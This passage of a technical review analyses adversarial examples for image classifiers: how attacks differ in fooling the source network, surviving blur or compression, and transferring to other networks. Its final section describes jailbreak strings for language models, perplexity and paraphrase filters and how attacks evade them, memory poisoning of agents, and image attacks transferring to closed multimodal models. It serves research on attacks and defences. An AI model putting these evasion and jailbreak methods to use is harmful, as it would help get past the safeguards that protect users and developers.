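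If the CIFAR-10 scores varied as much, the largest contrasts would still hold. OptMargin's survival rate under blur is more than 86 points above DeepFool's, and FGSM's transfer rate is almost 69 points above OptMargin's. The difference between FGSM and OptMargin under blur (94.2% against 92.9%) is too small to interpret, because with samples of this size it could easily be due to chance even if the code had no errors.

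Raising κ increased the survival rate under compression from 2.3% to 4.9%. Each rate comes from about 1,000 pictures and has a sampling error well under one point, so the increase is probably real for this network and this code. However, variation between runs of the kind Carlini measured on FGSM could be larger than the increase. The increase under blur, from 0.9% to 73.6%, is too large for either sampling error or variation between runs to explain.

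None of these calculations accounts for the choice of source model. All the attacks used one trained ResNet-20, and retraining it would shift its decision boundaries slightly.

### Budgets that people can see

Carlini's objection to the perturbation budgets affects FGSM and PGD most. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC uses L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, which are about three and six times the usual 0.031 (8/255). Carlini adds in the draft that people often struggle to classify CIFAR-10 images with a distortion of 0.1.

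If that is right, some of FGSM's pictures aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, since a person can no longer read them correctly. It would also weaken the evidence on transfer, because some of the 89.7% could come from damage to the pictures rather than from a weakness the networks share.

DEEPSEC's experiments on other settings use budgets as high as 0.5 and 0.6. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture plain grey, because no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. With 0.6, the attacker can set every value anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever it was before, and so can replace the picture with a low-contrast version of any other. A budget that large no longer ensures that the picture keeps its true class.

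In one of these experiments, an MNIST attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeds less often than one with 0.2, although the first attacker could always choose the smaller change. Carlini attributes this to FGSM, which always uses its whole budget in one step. FGSM's scores at ε = 0.1 are therefore not an upper limit for that budget, since a smaller step or several steps might work better.

Carlini argues that reporting a success rate is meaningless for attacks without a fixed budget, because an attack that can change the image by any amount can always succeed eventually. The useful figure is how large a change it needed. He names three such attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, and the same reasoning applies to DeepFool. DeepFool's misclassification rate of 100% mostly confirms that the search finished. The survival and transfer rates are more informative, though they too need to be reported with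 the perturbation size.

### Mixed norms and averages

DEEPSEC summarises each defence by its average result over all the attacks. Carlini explains that a score of 60% means an attacker fails 60% of the time when picking a kind of budget at random (L∞ half the time, L₂ 45% of the time and L₀ 5%) and then an attack of that kind at random. A real attacker would pick the attack that works best. Because it averages the results, DEEPSEC gives its highest score on CIFAR-10 to a simple form of adversarial training that other researchers had found weaker than training on PGD examples.

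The attack scores don't have this fault, because each attack has its own row. The mean transfer rate averages over three victim models, but it describes one attack under one set of conditions, so we can still say what it measures. An attacker who knew which model they faced would want the separate figures.

Mixing norms is a greater problem for one of DEEPSEC's general conclusions, that "L∞ attacks are much more transferable than others". Carlini points out that the study has only one L₀ attack, which is far too few to represent the class. The comparison with L₂ attacks is also unequal. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner try to keep the L₂ size of their perturbations low, and Mao and colleagues found that L₂ size matters much more for transfer than L∞ size. The conclusion might not hold if all the attacks had the same L₂ size.

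### Criticisms that concern only the defences

Several of Carlini's objections don't affect the attack scores. The main one is that Ling and colleagues tested each defence with attacks generated against an undefended network. He compares this to calling a computer more secure because it stores its bytes in an unusual order. Existing malware wouldn't run on it, but new malware written for it could do the same damage.

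He also found that DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training departs from the standard recipe in three ways. It trains on clean pictures as well as adversarial ones, uses a smaller network than the method calls for, and stops after 20 passes through the data instead of the original 83. These differences don't affect DeepFool's or OptMargin's scores, because no defended network was used to produce them.

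In the draft, Carlini also criticises Ling and colleagues for adjusting each detector's threshold to suit the attack, although a defender has to choose one before knowing the attack. The false-alarm rates still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%, which makes the detection rates hard to compare. Neither problem affects the AUCs for LID and feature squeezing, since an AUC doesn't depend on any single threshold.

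Carlini advises readers to disregard DEEPSEC's results on defences, except as a way to study transfer. The results can serve that purpose because DEEPSEC made the attacks on one network and tried them on another. This helps explain why the averages make FGSM look like the best attack, which Carlini criticises because FGSM is one of the weakest when the attacker has full access. FGSM also has a very high transfer rate to the undefended victims, so it is not surprising that it does well against defended networks that the attacker never used. The figures still need correcting for the examples that DEEPSEC left out, as the comparison between LLC and ILLC shows.

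### Does transfer depend on architecture?

Ling and colleagues also concluded that transfer does not depend on the victim's architecture, because the attacks did about as well on the completely different network as on the retrained copy of the source. If this were true, an attacker would not need to guess the victim's design. Later evidence contradicts this conclusion more clearly than any of DEEPSEC's other general conclusions.

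On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues' results for BSR showed a wide gap between a convolutional victim and a transformer. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) reports that the attack US-MM, made on a convolutional source, fooled seven other networks at rates from 29.1% to 94.3%. The published mean of 65.0% includes the source itself, at 100%. Without the source, the mean is 60.0%, which is far from both the lowest and highest rates.

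A wide spread could also arise because some networks are harder to fool whatever the source. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested attacks in both directions between the convolutional network Inception-v3 and the transformer ViT-B/16. All the methods tested did significantly worse from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 than in reverse. The difference between the two designs is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the gap. ViT-B/16 may be a better source, a harder victim, or both.

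The evidence is stronger where the best source changes with the victim. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues found that examples from ResNet-50 worked much better than examples from ViT-B on the older convolutional networks, but did poorly on transformers. If victims differed only in how hard they were to fool, the same source would have been better on all of them. Awad and colleagues similarly found an advantage for sources from the victim's own family. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that alter how gradients, tokens or attention work inside transformers and that transfer especially well to other transformers.

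DEEPSEC could hardly have found these differences, because researchers introduced vision transformers only after 2019. Its "completely different" victim was probably still a convolutional network, trained on the same small images as the source. The large budgets may also have hidden smaller differences. When an attack fools nearly every network nearly every time, or almost never fools any, the victim's design can make little measurable difference. FGSM is close to the first extreme, and Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 is close to the second.

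Alecci and colleagues used only convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11), with large perturbations, and architecture still made the biggest difference to their results. DEEPSEC's finding therefore doesn't hold for convolutional networks in general either. It may hold for the networks that Ling and colleagues trained, but with one source model and three victim models, the study had very little chance of finding an exception.

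A better test would keep the retrained copy and add many more designs. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) does this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with eight models, including transformers and convolutional networks. Every model serves as both source and victim, and each pair is tested on 1,000 pictures that both models classify correctly. When the source and victim have the same design, the study uses a second, separately trained copy. It omits these copies on ImageNet because training them was too expensive, so its ImageNet results can't show how much less well attacks transfer to a different architecture than to a retrained copy of the same one.

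Awad and colleagues had 72 models, and testing all 5,184 pairs would have been impractical, so they used a smaller set chosen to separate the effects of architecture, training method and model size. DEEPSEC's three victim models deliberately vary only architecture. They are also undefended, and Wang and colleagues warn that an attack's performance on undefended networks doesn't always match its performance on defended ones. FGSM's 89.7% therefore applies to undefended CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 0.1, and there is no good reason to expect a similar rate elsewhere.

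## The argument that the three properties are separate, and the objections to it

DEEPSEC's scores suggest that fooling the source model, surviving preprocessing and transferring are separate properties, in the sense that an attack with one of them doesn't necessarily have another. The properties may still be correlated, with attacks that do well on one test usually doing well on the others.

The argument for separateness has three premises:

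1. The tests are different. They check f(x'), f(T(x')) and g(x'), and the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to another.
2. Some attacks pass one test and fail another.
3. These mixed results don't come only from differences in perturbation size or confidence.

The first premise is true by definition. DeepFool's failure under blur and OptMargin's poor transfer support the second. The third is the hardest to establish because DEEPSEC's attacks produced perturbations of very different sizes.

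### A four-pixel example

A small linear model shows that the properties can come apart even when size and confidence are equal. Take a ring of four pixels with values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and a plain grey picture in which every value is 0. Define two patterns:

A = (1, −1, 1, −1)

S = (1, 1, −1, −1)

The source model multiplies the pixels by the weights A + S = (2, 0, 0, −2), adds up the products and adds 1.5 to get a score. The victim does the same with the weights A. Both models output "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative, so both classify the grey picture as a cat, with a score of 1.5.

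One attacker adds −0.8A to the picture and another adds −0.8S. Both perturbations have an L∞ size of 0.8 and an L₂ size of 1.6. Since A·A = S·S = 4 and A·S = 0, each lowers the source's score by 3.2, to −1.7. If a logistic function turns scores into probabilities, the source is 85% confident in "dog" both times. The blur from the earlier ring example erases A and halves S, which gives these scores:

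| Perturbation | Source | Source after blur | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −0.8A | −1.7 | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| −0.8S | −1.7 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The first perturbation transfers but fails after the blur, and the second survives the blur but has no effect on the victim. A change of 0.8 is very large, but the result doesn't require a change of that size. If both models' weights were 100 times larger, perturbations of 0.008 would produce the same scores, and 0.008 on this scale is about one of the 255 brightness steps.

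An ordinary attacker would choose neither perturbation. FGSM follows the source's gradient, A + S, so with ε = 0.8 it adds (−0.8, 0, 0, 0.8). The scores are then −1.7 on the source, 0.7 after the blur and −0.1 on the victim, so the attack transfers but doesn't survive the blur. If the attacker instead computes the gradient through the blur, the gradient is S/2 and FGSM adds exactly −0.8S. The attack then survives the blur but has no effect on the victim.

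The example proves only that the properties can separate. How often they do so in real attacks is an empirical question.

### How much size and confidence explain

Someone could object that all three tests measure the same thing, the strength of the attack. A perturbation that is larger, or that causes a more confident misclassification, should be harder to remove by blurring and more likely to fool another network.

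Perturbation size does greatly affect how well attacks transfer. When Zhao and colleagues halved the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255, the success rate of PGD examples made on ResNet-50 fell from 79.6% to 53.9% on DenseNet121. The success rate of CDA, a generator-based attack, fell from 82.1% to 15.9% on ViT.

But transfer depends on more than the size of the perturbation. If only size mattered, halving the budget would weaken every attack and leave their order roughly the same, yet CDA falls from first to 19th of the 25 attacks and variants on ViT. CDA's generator produces a perturbation of any size, which the attacker then clips to the budget, so a tight budget may cut off the parts of the pattern that matter for transfer.

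A better attack can also make up for a smaller budget. These are success rates for PGD with the full budget and FIA with half of it:

| Attack | Budget | DenseNet121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16/255 | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| FIA | 8/255 | 84.1% | 83.8% | 58.4% | 26.2% |

FIA's typical change per value is about 35% smaller, judging by PSNR, but it does better on all four victim models. Four other attacks at half the budget also do better on all four: NAA, IAA, GAPF and one variant of RFA.

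When all attacks have the same L∞ budget, PSNR also gives a rough idea of how much of the variation in transfer the size of the change explains. The correlation between PSNR and transfer, calculated from Zhao and colleagues' results at 16/255, is −0.56 for ViT, so the mean squared size of the change accounts for about a third of the variation between attacks. For VGG-19 the correlation is 0.02, so size explains almost none of the variation, though there is little to explain because many attacks succeed more than 90% of the time on that model.

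Confidence explains even less in DEEPSEC, where raising κ made far more Carlini-Wagner examples survive blur, but nearly all still failed after compression. *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks* (Chitic, Topal and Leprévost, 2022) provides a more direct test by comparing two attacks with equal confidence. The attacks are BIM and an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates and recombines pictures using only the model's probability for the target class. Both had an L∞ budget of 8/255. The comparison covers 437 picture-network pairs in which both attacks raised the target class's probability to at least 99.9%.

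The researchers then cut each altered picture into quarters, rearranged them and showed the result to the source model again. Websites wouldn't process pictures this way, but the rearrangement is still a transformation T. The model still chose the target class for 41.8% of BIM's pictures but only 4.5% of the evolutionary algorithm's. It chose a wrong class for 77.7% of BIM's pictures and 37.7% of the evolutionary algorithm's, compared with 11.6% of rearranged but unattacked pictures.

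When transferred to another network, 5.4% of BIM's examples made it choose the target class and 3.2% made it choose a different wrong class. For the evolutionary algorithm, the figures were 0% and 5.5%. BIM's examples survived the rearrangement far better but transferred only slightly better, although both attacks had the same budget and almost the same confidence.

Size is unlikely to explain BIM's advantage. Most of BIM's changes were small, while the evolutionary algorithm's were spread more evenly up to the limit, so BIM's perturbations were probably smaller in L₂ size. Chitic and colleagues amplified the perturbations up to three times their original strength. In the example they present as typical, BIM's perturbation eventually fooled other networks, but the evolutionary algorithm's never did. Random noise amplified in the same way had almost no effect, which suggests that a perturbation's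 pattern matters as well as its size.

Whether an attack survives preprocessing also depends on the source model. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 on ten networks, using 1,000 pictures that all of them classified correctly. The attack fooled every network on at least 98.4% of the pictures. After JPEG compression at quality 65, it still fooled the transformer ViT-B-16 on 90.2% of them, but ResNet-50 on only 27.9%. Neither the budget nor the success rate before compression can explain a gap that large. Some of it might be due to a difference in how confidently the two networks were fooled.

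### Whether a preprocessor is just part of another victim

Another objection is that preprocessing-robustness is, by definition, only one kind of transferability. If the preprocessor T and the source model f are treated as a single model, h(x) = f(T(x)), then testing whether an example survives preprocessing is the same as testing whether it transfers from f to h.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is useful only if h behaves like other victims. If it does, the attacks that transfer best to a different network should also be the ones that best survive preprocessing. Purifiers are a good place to look, because Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested many attacks on ViT and on classifiers behind two purifiers. One is DiffPure, and the other is NRP, a network that its designers trained to remove adversarial perturbations. Some pairs of attacks change places depending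 on the victim:

| Study | Attack | ViT | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | PGD | 21.2% | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | CDA | 82.1% | 3.9% | 62.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | VMI-FGSM | 31.9% | 61.3% | 22.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | PI-FGSM (patch-wise) | 16.3% | 60.1% | 38.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | DIM | 27.5% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | TIM | 15.3% | 56.6% | 32.3% |

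CDA is far more effective than PGD against ViT, but far less effective after the images are purified with NRP. Three details complicate what looks like strong evidence against the objection.

The first is the classifier behind each purifier. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, DiffPure protects a WideResNet-50-2, so an example made on ResNet-50 has to get past the purifier and fool a different network. They don't name the classifier behind NRP. If it was the source ResNet-50, PGD had a large advantage in the NRP test that it didn't have on ViT. CDA's low score is easier to interpret. CDA fools all three undefended convolutional victims at least 97.8% of the time, so the purifier almost certainly caused the drop to 3.9%.

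The purifier's training also matters. Zhao and colleagues explain that NRP was trained on smooth, "semantic" perturbations similar to those that generators produce, while DiffPure works with fine random noise. Each would therefore be good at removing perturbations like the ones it works with. If so, CDA fails against NRP because NRP was trained on similar attacks, and a purifier trained on something else might let CDA through, as DiffPure does.

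Some of the NRP scores are still odd. The classifier behind NRP gets 9.8% of unaltered pictures wrong, but only 2.0% of those altered by GAP, another generator-based attack. A purifier could damage clean pictures more than attacked ones, particularly if it always removes something, but this is surprising. Two closely related momentum attacks, MI and NI, score 49.4% and 83.3% through NRP, although they are within two percentage points of each other on ViT and DiffPure. In Wang and colleagues' results, MI and NI have almost equal NRP scores, at 58.5% and 57.7%. The similarity between a purifier's training data and an attack can't easily explain why such similar attacks differ by 34 points in one study and by less than one in the other.

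The reversals under DiffPure are better evidence because they appear in two separate pairs of attacks and don't depend on a purifier trained against particular perturbations. PI-FGSM spreads changes that exceed the budget over neighbouring pixels, and TIM blurs the gradient. Both tend to produce coarse patterns, which DiffPure's noise probably disturbs less than fine ones. The same patterns do relatively badly on ViT.

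A few pairs can't show how common such reversals are. The correlation between attacks' success on ViT and their success through each purifier uses all the results:

| Attacks | ViT and DiffPure | ViT and NRP |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, all 25 attacks and variants | 0.85 | −0.48 |
| Zhao and colleagues, without the five generators | 0.85 | −0.26 |
| Wang and colleagues, 27 gradient-based attacks | 0.87 | 0.91 |

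These figures, calculated from the published success rates, support the objection considerably. The attacks rank in much the same order against a classifier with DiffPure in front of it as they do against ViT. In Zhao and colleagues' results, ViT correlates even more strongly with DiffPure than with VGG-19, an ordinary undefended network (0.46 for VGG-19), partly because so many attacks score near 100% on VGG-19. The ranking with NRP is similar to ViT's in one study but not in the other, and the generators explain only some of that mismatch.

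The objection is much weaker for light preprocessing. Zhao and colleagues also tried three simpler defences: reducing each colour channel to 2 bits, replacing random pixels with nearby ones and then denoising, and random resizing with padding. PGD still succeeded on 100%, 100% and 98.2% of pictures, respectively. The defended classifier was probably the source ResNet-50, since PGD reached only 79.6% on the undefended victim it fooled most often.

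With a budget of 16/255, plain PGD almost always survives these transformations but fools ViT on about a fifth of pictures. Counting both results as transfer would hide the difference between slightly disturbing the source model's input and switching to a network with different weights. It would also hide that an attacker can prepare much more directly for a known T than for an unknown g. DiffPure in front of an unfamiliar classifier combines both problems, so it isn't surprising that its results resemble those for transfer.

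### Whether the properties share a cause

Another objection, based on the high correlations, is that survival and transfer may depend on a single underlying quality, since averaging gradients over random transformations can improve both.

One candidate is flatness. A broad region of high loss, which helps an example transfer, should also help it withstand the small changes that compression makes. Wang and colleagues conclude that seeking flat regions tends to improve transferability, and their results include several relevant attacks, all made on ResNet-50:

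| Attack | What it changes | VGG-16 | ViT | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | nothing | 36.5% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| PGN | looks for regions where the gradient is small | 88.7% | 50.1% | 44.5% |
| MEF | looks for regions where even the worst nearby loss is high | 95.3% | 68.4% | 44.3% |
| BSR | shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture | 96.8% | 54.3% | 32.4% |
| MFI | mixes in fine detail from other pictures | 84.6% | 45.0% | 46.5% |

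MEF and PGN, the two attacks that seek flat regions, both improve greatly on I-FGSM against ViT and DiffPure, as we would expect if the properties had a shared cause. However, MEF beats PGN by 18 points on ViT but doesn't beat it through DiffPure. BSR does better than MFI on both ordinary networks but 14 points worse through DiffPure. How much a change to an attack helps therefore depends on the victim, even if most changes help against all of them to some degree.

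These results also can't isolate the effect of flatness. PGN and MEF use momentum and gradients averaged over several points, so they differ from I-FGSM in more than one way. If the classifier behind DiffPure isn't the source model, the last column measures both survival of purification and transfer, which explains some of its correlation with ViT.

Frequency is another possible cause. JPEG and blur remove fine patterns more than coarse ones, so an attack that relies on coarse patterns should survive them better and also transfer better to victims that depend on coarse patterns. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) found that transformers rely more than convolutional networks on low frequencies, which are the coarse patterns, and on phase, which is where each wave peaks in the picture. *On the Adversarial Robustness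 of Vision Transformers* (2021) filtered PGD perturbations to keep only the coarse part or only the fine part. Transformers withstood fine perturbations better than convolutional networks did, but some versions with added convolutional or similar blocks lost this advantage.

Chitic and colleagues' comparison fits this account. BIM's perturbations were mostly coarse, while the evolutionary algorithm spread its changes over all frequencies. When the researchers removed one frequency band at a time, losing the low frequencies reduced the target class's probability the most for both attacks. BIM needed only the lower part of the spectrum to work, while the evolutionary algorithm needed nearly all of it. BIM also transferred slightly better. This is weak evidence that frequency causes the difference, because the comparison covers only two attacks and they differ in many other ways.

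Aldahdooh and colleagues tested a wider range of source models and also let the attacker prepare for the preprocessing by optimising over several transformations. The table gives the network's error rate on PGD examples made for it, with the prepared attacker's result second:

| Source | JPEG, quality 65 | Denoising (non-local means) | Slight crop and rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 90.2% → 94.8% | 35.9% → 86.4% | 96.4% → 95.6% |
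| T2T-ViT-24 (merges neighbouring patches) | 23.9% → 70.1% | 18.1% → 66.0% | 67.4% → 63.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 27.9% → 85.4% | 26.9% → 81.3% | 86.8% → 79.4% |

Examples made on the plain transformer survive JPEG compression far better than those made on ResNet-50. Examples made on the hybrid T2T-ViT survive about as well as those made on ResNet-50, as the frequency account predicts for a transformer that has become more sensitive to fine patterns. Aldahdooh and colleagues also report that examples from two query-based attacks transfer much better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. Examples made on transformers therefore seem both to survive and to transfer better, although convolutional networks may just be easier to fool with any perturbation.

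Other results in the same study are harder to reconcile with this account. In the pictures analysed, perturbations made on ResNet-50 were often concentrated at low frequencies, while those made on ViT-B-16 were spread over the whole spectrum. On this account, JPEG should have damaged the transformer's perturbations more, but it damaged them much less. Perhaps the transformer responds mainly to the low-frequency part of its perturbation, so losing the rest has little effect. If so, an attacker can't predict whether a perturbation will survive from its spectrum alone, because survival also depends on which frequencies the model uses.

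Survival also varies widely between transformations. ViT-B-16's examples do well after JPEG and badly after non-local means denoising, which replaces each patch with an average of similar patches nearby. When the attacker prepared for the transformations, survival rose under denoising and JPEG but fell slightly after cropping on nine of the ten networks. Preprocessing-robustness is therefore not itself a single quality. The study doesn't report whether the prepared attacker's examples also transferred better, which the objection needs to show.

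PI-FGSM and TIM provide the strongest evidence against frequency as the only cause. These attacks did well through DiffPure but not on ViT, and they should have done well on both if coarse patterns were enough for both properties. Coarseness probably helps a perturbation survive the added noise, but the perturbation must still match features that the victim uses. Similarly, in the four-pixel example, S is coarser than A and survives the blur but has no effect on a victim that uses only A.

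Even a shared cause wouldn't make the properties identical. Flatness could improve both preprocessing-robustness and transferability on average, but particular attacks could still be much better at one than the other.

### Which implications fail

If having one property guaranteed having another, none of these results would occur:

| Claim | Result against it |
|---|---|
| An attack that fools the source survives preprocessing | DeepFool fools the source on 100% of pictures, and 6.4% of its examples survive blur |
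| An attack that fools the source transfers | OptMargin succeeds on 100% of pictures on the source and 20.9% on other networks |
| An attack that survives preprocessing transfers | PGD succeeds on 100% of pictures after reduction to 2 bits and 21.2% on ViT |
| An attack that transfers survives preprocessing | CDA succeeds on 82.1% of pictures on ViT and 3.9% through NRP |
| An attack that transfers fools its source at least as often | DeCoWA succeeds on 98.7% of pictures on VGG-16 and 92.6% on its source |
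| An attack that transfers goes unnoticed | CDA transfers very well and has the lowest PSNR of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested |

The first three claims are clearly false. The evidence against the fourth is weaker, because CDA's generator was trained using a ResNet-152 that may not be the classifier behind NRP, and NRP's training gives it an advantage against this kind of attack. The four-pixel example shows that an attack can transfer well and still fail under preprocessing, but this combination may be rare with ordinary preprocessing, since none of DEEPSEC's 16 attacks transferred well and then failed under a mild blur.

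DeCoWA, which warps the picture before computing each gradient, must have fooled VGG-16 on at least 6.1% of pictures without fooling its source model, ResNet-50. VGG-16 may have already misclassified some of those pictures before the attack. Any that it had classified correctly are examples of transferability without evasiveness.

The remaining correlations are useful for choosing between attacks. An attacker who knows only how well each attack works against ViT could make a good guess about which would get through DiffPure, but not about which would get through NRP. However, researchers designed most of these attacks to transfer, and the correlations might be weaker among attacks designed to survive preprocessing.

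They also compare attacks as a whole, not individual pictures. As with fooling a classifier and escaping its detector, we can't tell from separate survival and transfer rates how many pictures pass both tests, or whether a particular picture would get past a website's filter.

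## The three properties in language and vision-language models

A classifier's output f(x') is wrong if it differs from y, but language and vision-language models output free text. Most attacks on them aim either to make the model describe a picture falsely or to jailbreak it, so that it answers a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. The tests on f(x'), f(T(x')) and g(x') still apply to both goals, but "wrong", "small change" and "transformation" need new definitions.

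### A judged answer instead of a wrong class

Most studies use a judge, usually another language model, to score each answer, rather than checking for a wrong class as with classifiers. The success rate is the share of answers that score above a threshold. This rate can greatly overstate an attack's effect, because the model may give the unwanted answer without any attack.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested an existing jailbreak attack that adds an optimised string of tokens (words or fragments of words) to a harmful request. The source models were Vicuna and Guanaco, two small open language models. These are the shares of harmful requests that counted as successes:

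| Model | Role | Request alone | With the string | String, paraphrased | String, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | source | 5–6% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco | source | 31% | 95–96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca | victim | 95% | 96% | 88% | – |
| Falcon | victim | 78% | 70% | – | 78% |

There is little sign that the attack transferred to any of the four victims. With the string, it succeeded on 96% of requests on Alpaca and 70% on Falcon, but Alpaca answers 95% of the requests without the string, and Falcon answers more of them without it than with it. On ChatGLM and MPT-Chat, the attack succeeded on only 4% and 12% of requests.

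### Fluency instead of a perturbation budget

Jain and colleagues argue that an Lp budget makes little sense for text typed into a language model, since nobody inspects the input and so the attacker gains little by hiding the change. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. The attack they tested used 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimate that such attacks require five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

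Undetectability still matters, because the string is usually gibberish and a program can look for that. The standard detector measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text surprising. For a text of n tokens,

log PPL(x) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity is 50. If the text has 30 tokens, adding 20 with a probability of 1/10,000 each raises its perplexity to about 420, but if it has 480 tokens, adding the same 20 raises it only to about 62. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by checking short stretches of the text separately.

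Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in their test set. At most 1% of the attacked prompts passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one. However, the plain filter also blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one about 9%. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, sets its threshold the same way to avoid blocking any natural requests. The earlier results suggest that this threshold can still block some, because ordinary instructions can have higher perplexity than any harmful request in the test set.

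The attack became much weaker when the attacker also tried to keep perplexity low. The best variant succeeded on 52% of requests, and 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% both succeeded and passed. By contrast, Carlini and Wagner needed only a slightly larger perturbation to fool an image classifier and its detector together. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to search over discrete text, and warn that better search methods could remove it.

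Attacks that produce natural-looking text are harder to filter. *MemPoison* (2026) tests false entries planted in an AI agent's long-term memory and finds that a perplexity filter strict enough to be useful against them also makes the agent perform worse.

### Paraphrase and retokenisation instead of blur

In paraphrasing, another language model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the victim model. On Vicuna, 79 of 100 attacked requests succeeded before paraphrasing and 5 afterwards. No failed attack became a success, so the survival rate was 5/79, about 6%. The adversarial string may not have caused even these five successes, since about as many requests succeed without it.

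Unlike a blur, the paraphraser can also refuse to rewrite a harmful request, which explains why Alpaca's rate fell below its rate without an attack. The survival rate therefore reflects both the paraphrasing and the second model's safety training, and doesn't distinguish their effects. Paraphrasing also lowered the models' scores on ordinary instructions by 10–15%.

Retokenisation doesn't change the text but randomly splits some of its tokens into smaller pieces. It weakened the attack less than paraphrasing did, and it raised the rate at which Vicuna complied with unattacked harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspect that safety training works less well on text split in unusual ways. Experimenters therefore also need to measure the rate for f(T(x)), as they do with compressed pictures.

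### Images that failed to transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an optimised image can jailbreak models it was not made for. The study used more than 40 open models. In most of these, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a small network connects the encoder to a language model. Claude 3 Opus judged whether the answers were both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim.

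Every adversarial image worked on the model it was optimised for, but hardly any worked on another model, even if the two shared a vision encoder or a language model. Optimising an image on eight models together didn't improve transfer. The images could start as random noise and didn't have to resemble any particular picture, so a tight perturbation budget can't explain the failure.

Transfer did occur between near-copies. On models that started from the same weights as the source but were trained on additional data, the image raised the judge's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. Jointly attacking eight models closely related to a victim raised the victim's score almost to the maximum, except when the victim had gone through a different sequence of training stages. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks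 are impossible.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation. Suppose one network computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x. A second network computes the same function but stores a rotated representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and reads it with the weights Qᵀw. Changing x affects both outputs equally, but adding the same vector δ to both representations changes the first output by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). For the δ of a given length that most increases the first output, the fraction of the change that transfers is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the magnitude of this cosine is typically about √(2/(πH)), or 0.012 for H = 4,096.

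They suggest that text is a shared input for vision-language models, while an image acts more like a change to the internal representation, because each model's connecting network translates it differently. In support of this, they optimised strings on pairs of models from the suite that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. These strings transferred to 14 other models with success rates from 0% to 100%. Direct changes to internal representations transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model, whose representations had cosine similarities above 0.9, but mostly failed to transfer between independently developed language models, where the similarity was below 0.05.

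The theory is less convincing as a general account of altered pictures. An attacker changes the same pixels whether the target is a classifier or a vision-language model. Gupta and colleagues also tested only models with a separate connecting network, and newer work shows that altered pictures can transfer very well when the attacker wants the model to give a false description.

### Images that transfer to closed models

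*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents IAU-FOA, an attack that changes a source picture until five open models give it features like those of a target picture of something else. The closed model under attack then describes the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a success.

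All the attacks below had an L∞ budget of 16/255, and each rate comes from 1,000 pairs of pictures. The last four rows are from a further test in August 2026:

| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
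| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |

Jia and colleagues tuned some of IAU-FOA's settings on the six closed models in their main comparison, which may have inflated its results on those models. They didn't tune it on the five models in the August test, yet its average lead over MPCAttack was larger there, at 21.5 percentage points compared with 16.1, so tuning is unlikely to explain the lead.

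These are targeted attacks, which transferred poorly between ImageNet classifiers in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The newer attacks use several source models, and their task may also be easier, because a description only has to share the target's subject, while a classifier has to pick the target class out of a thousand.

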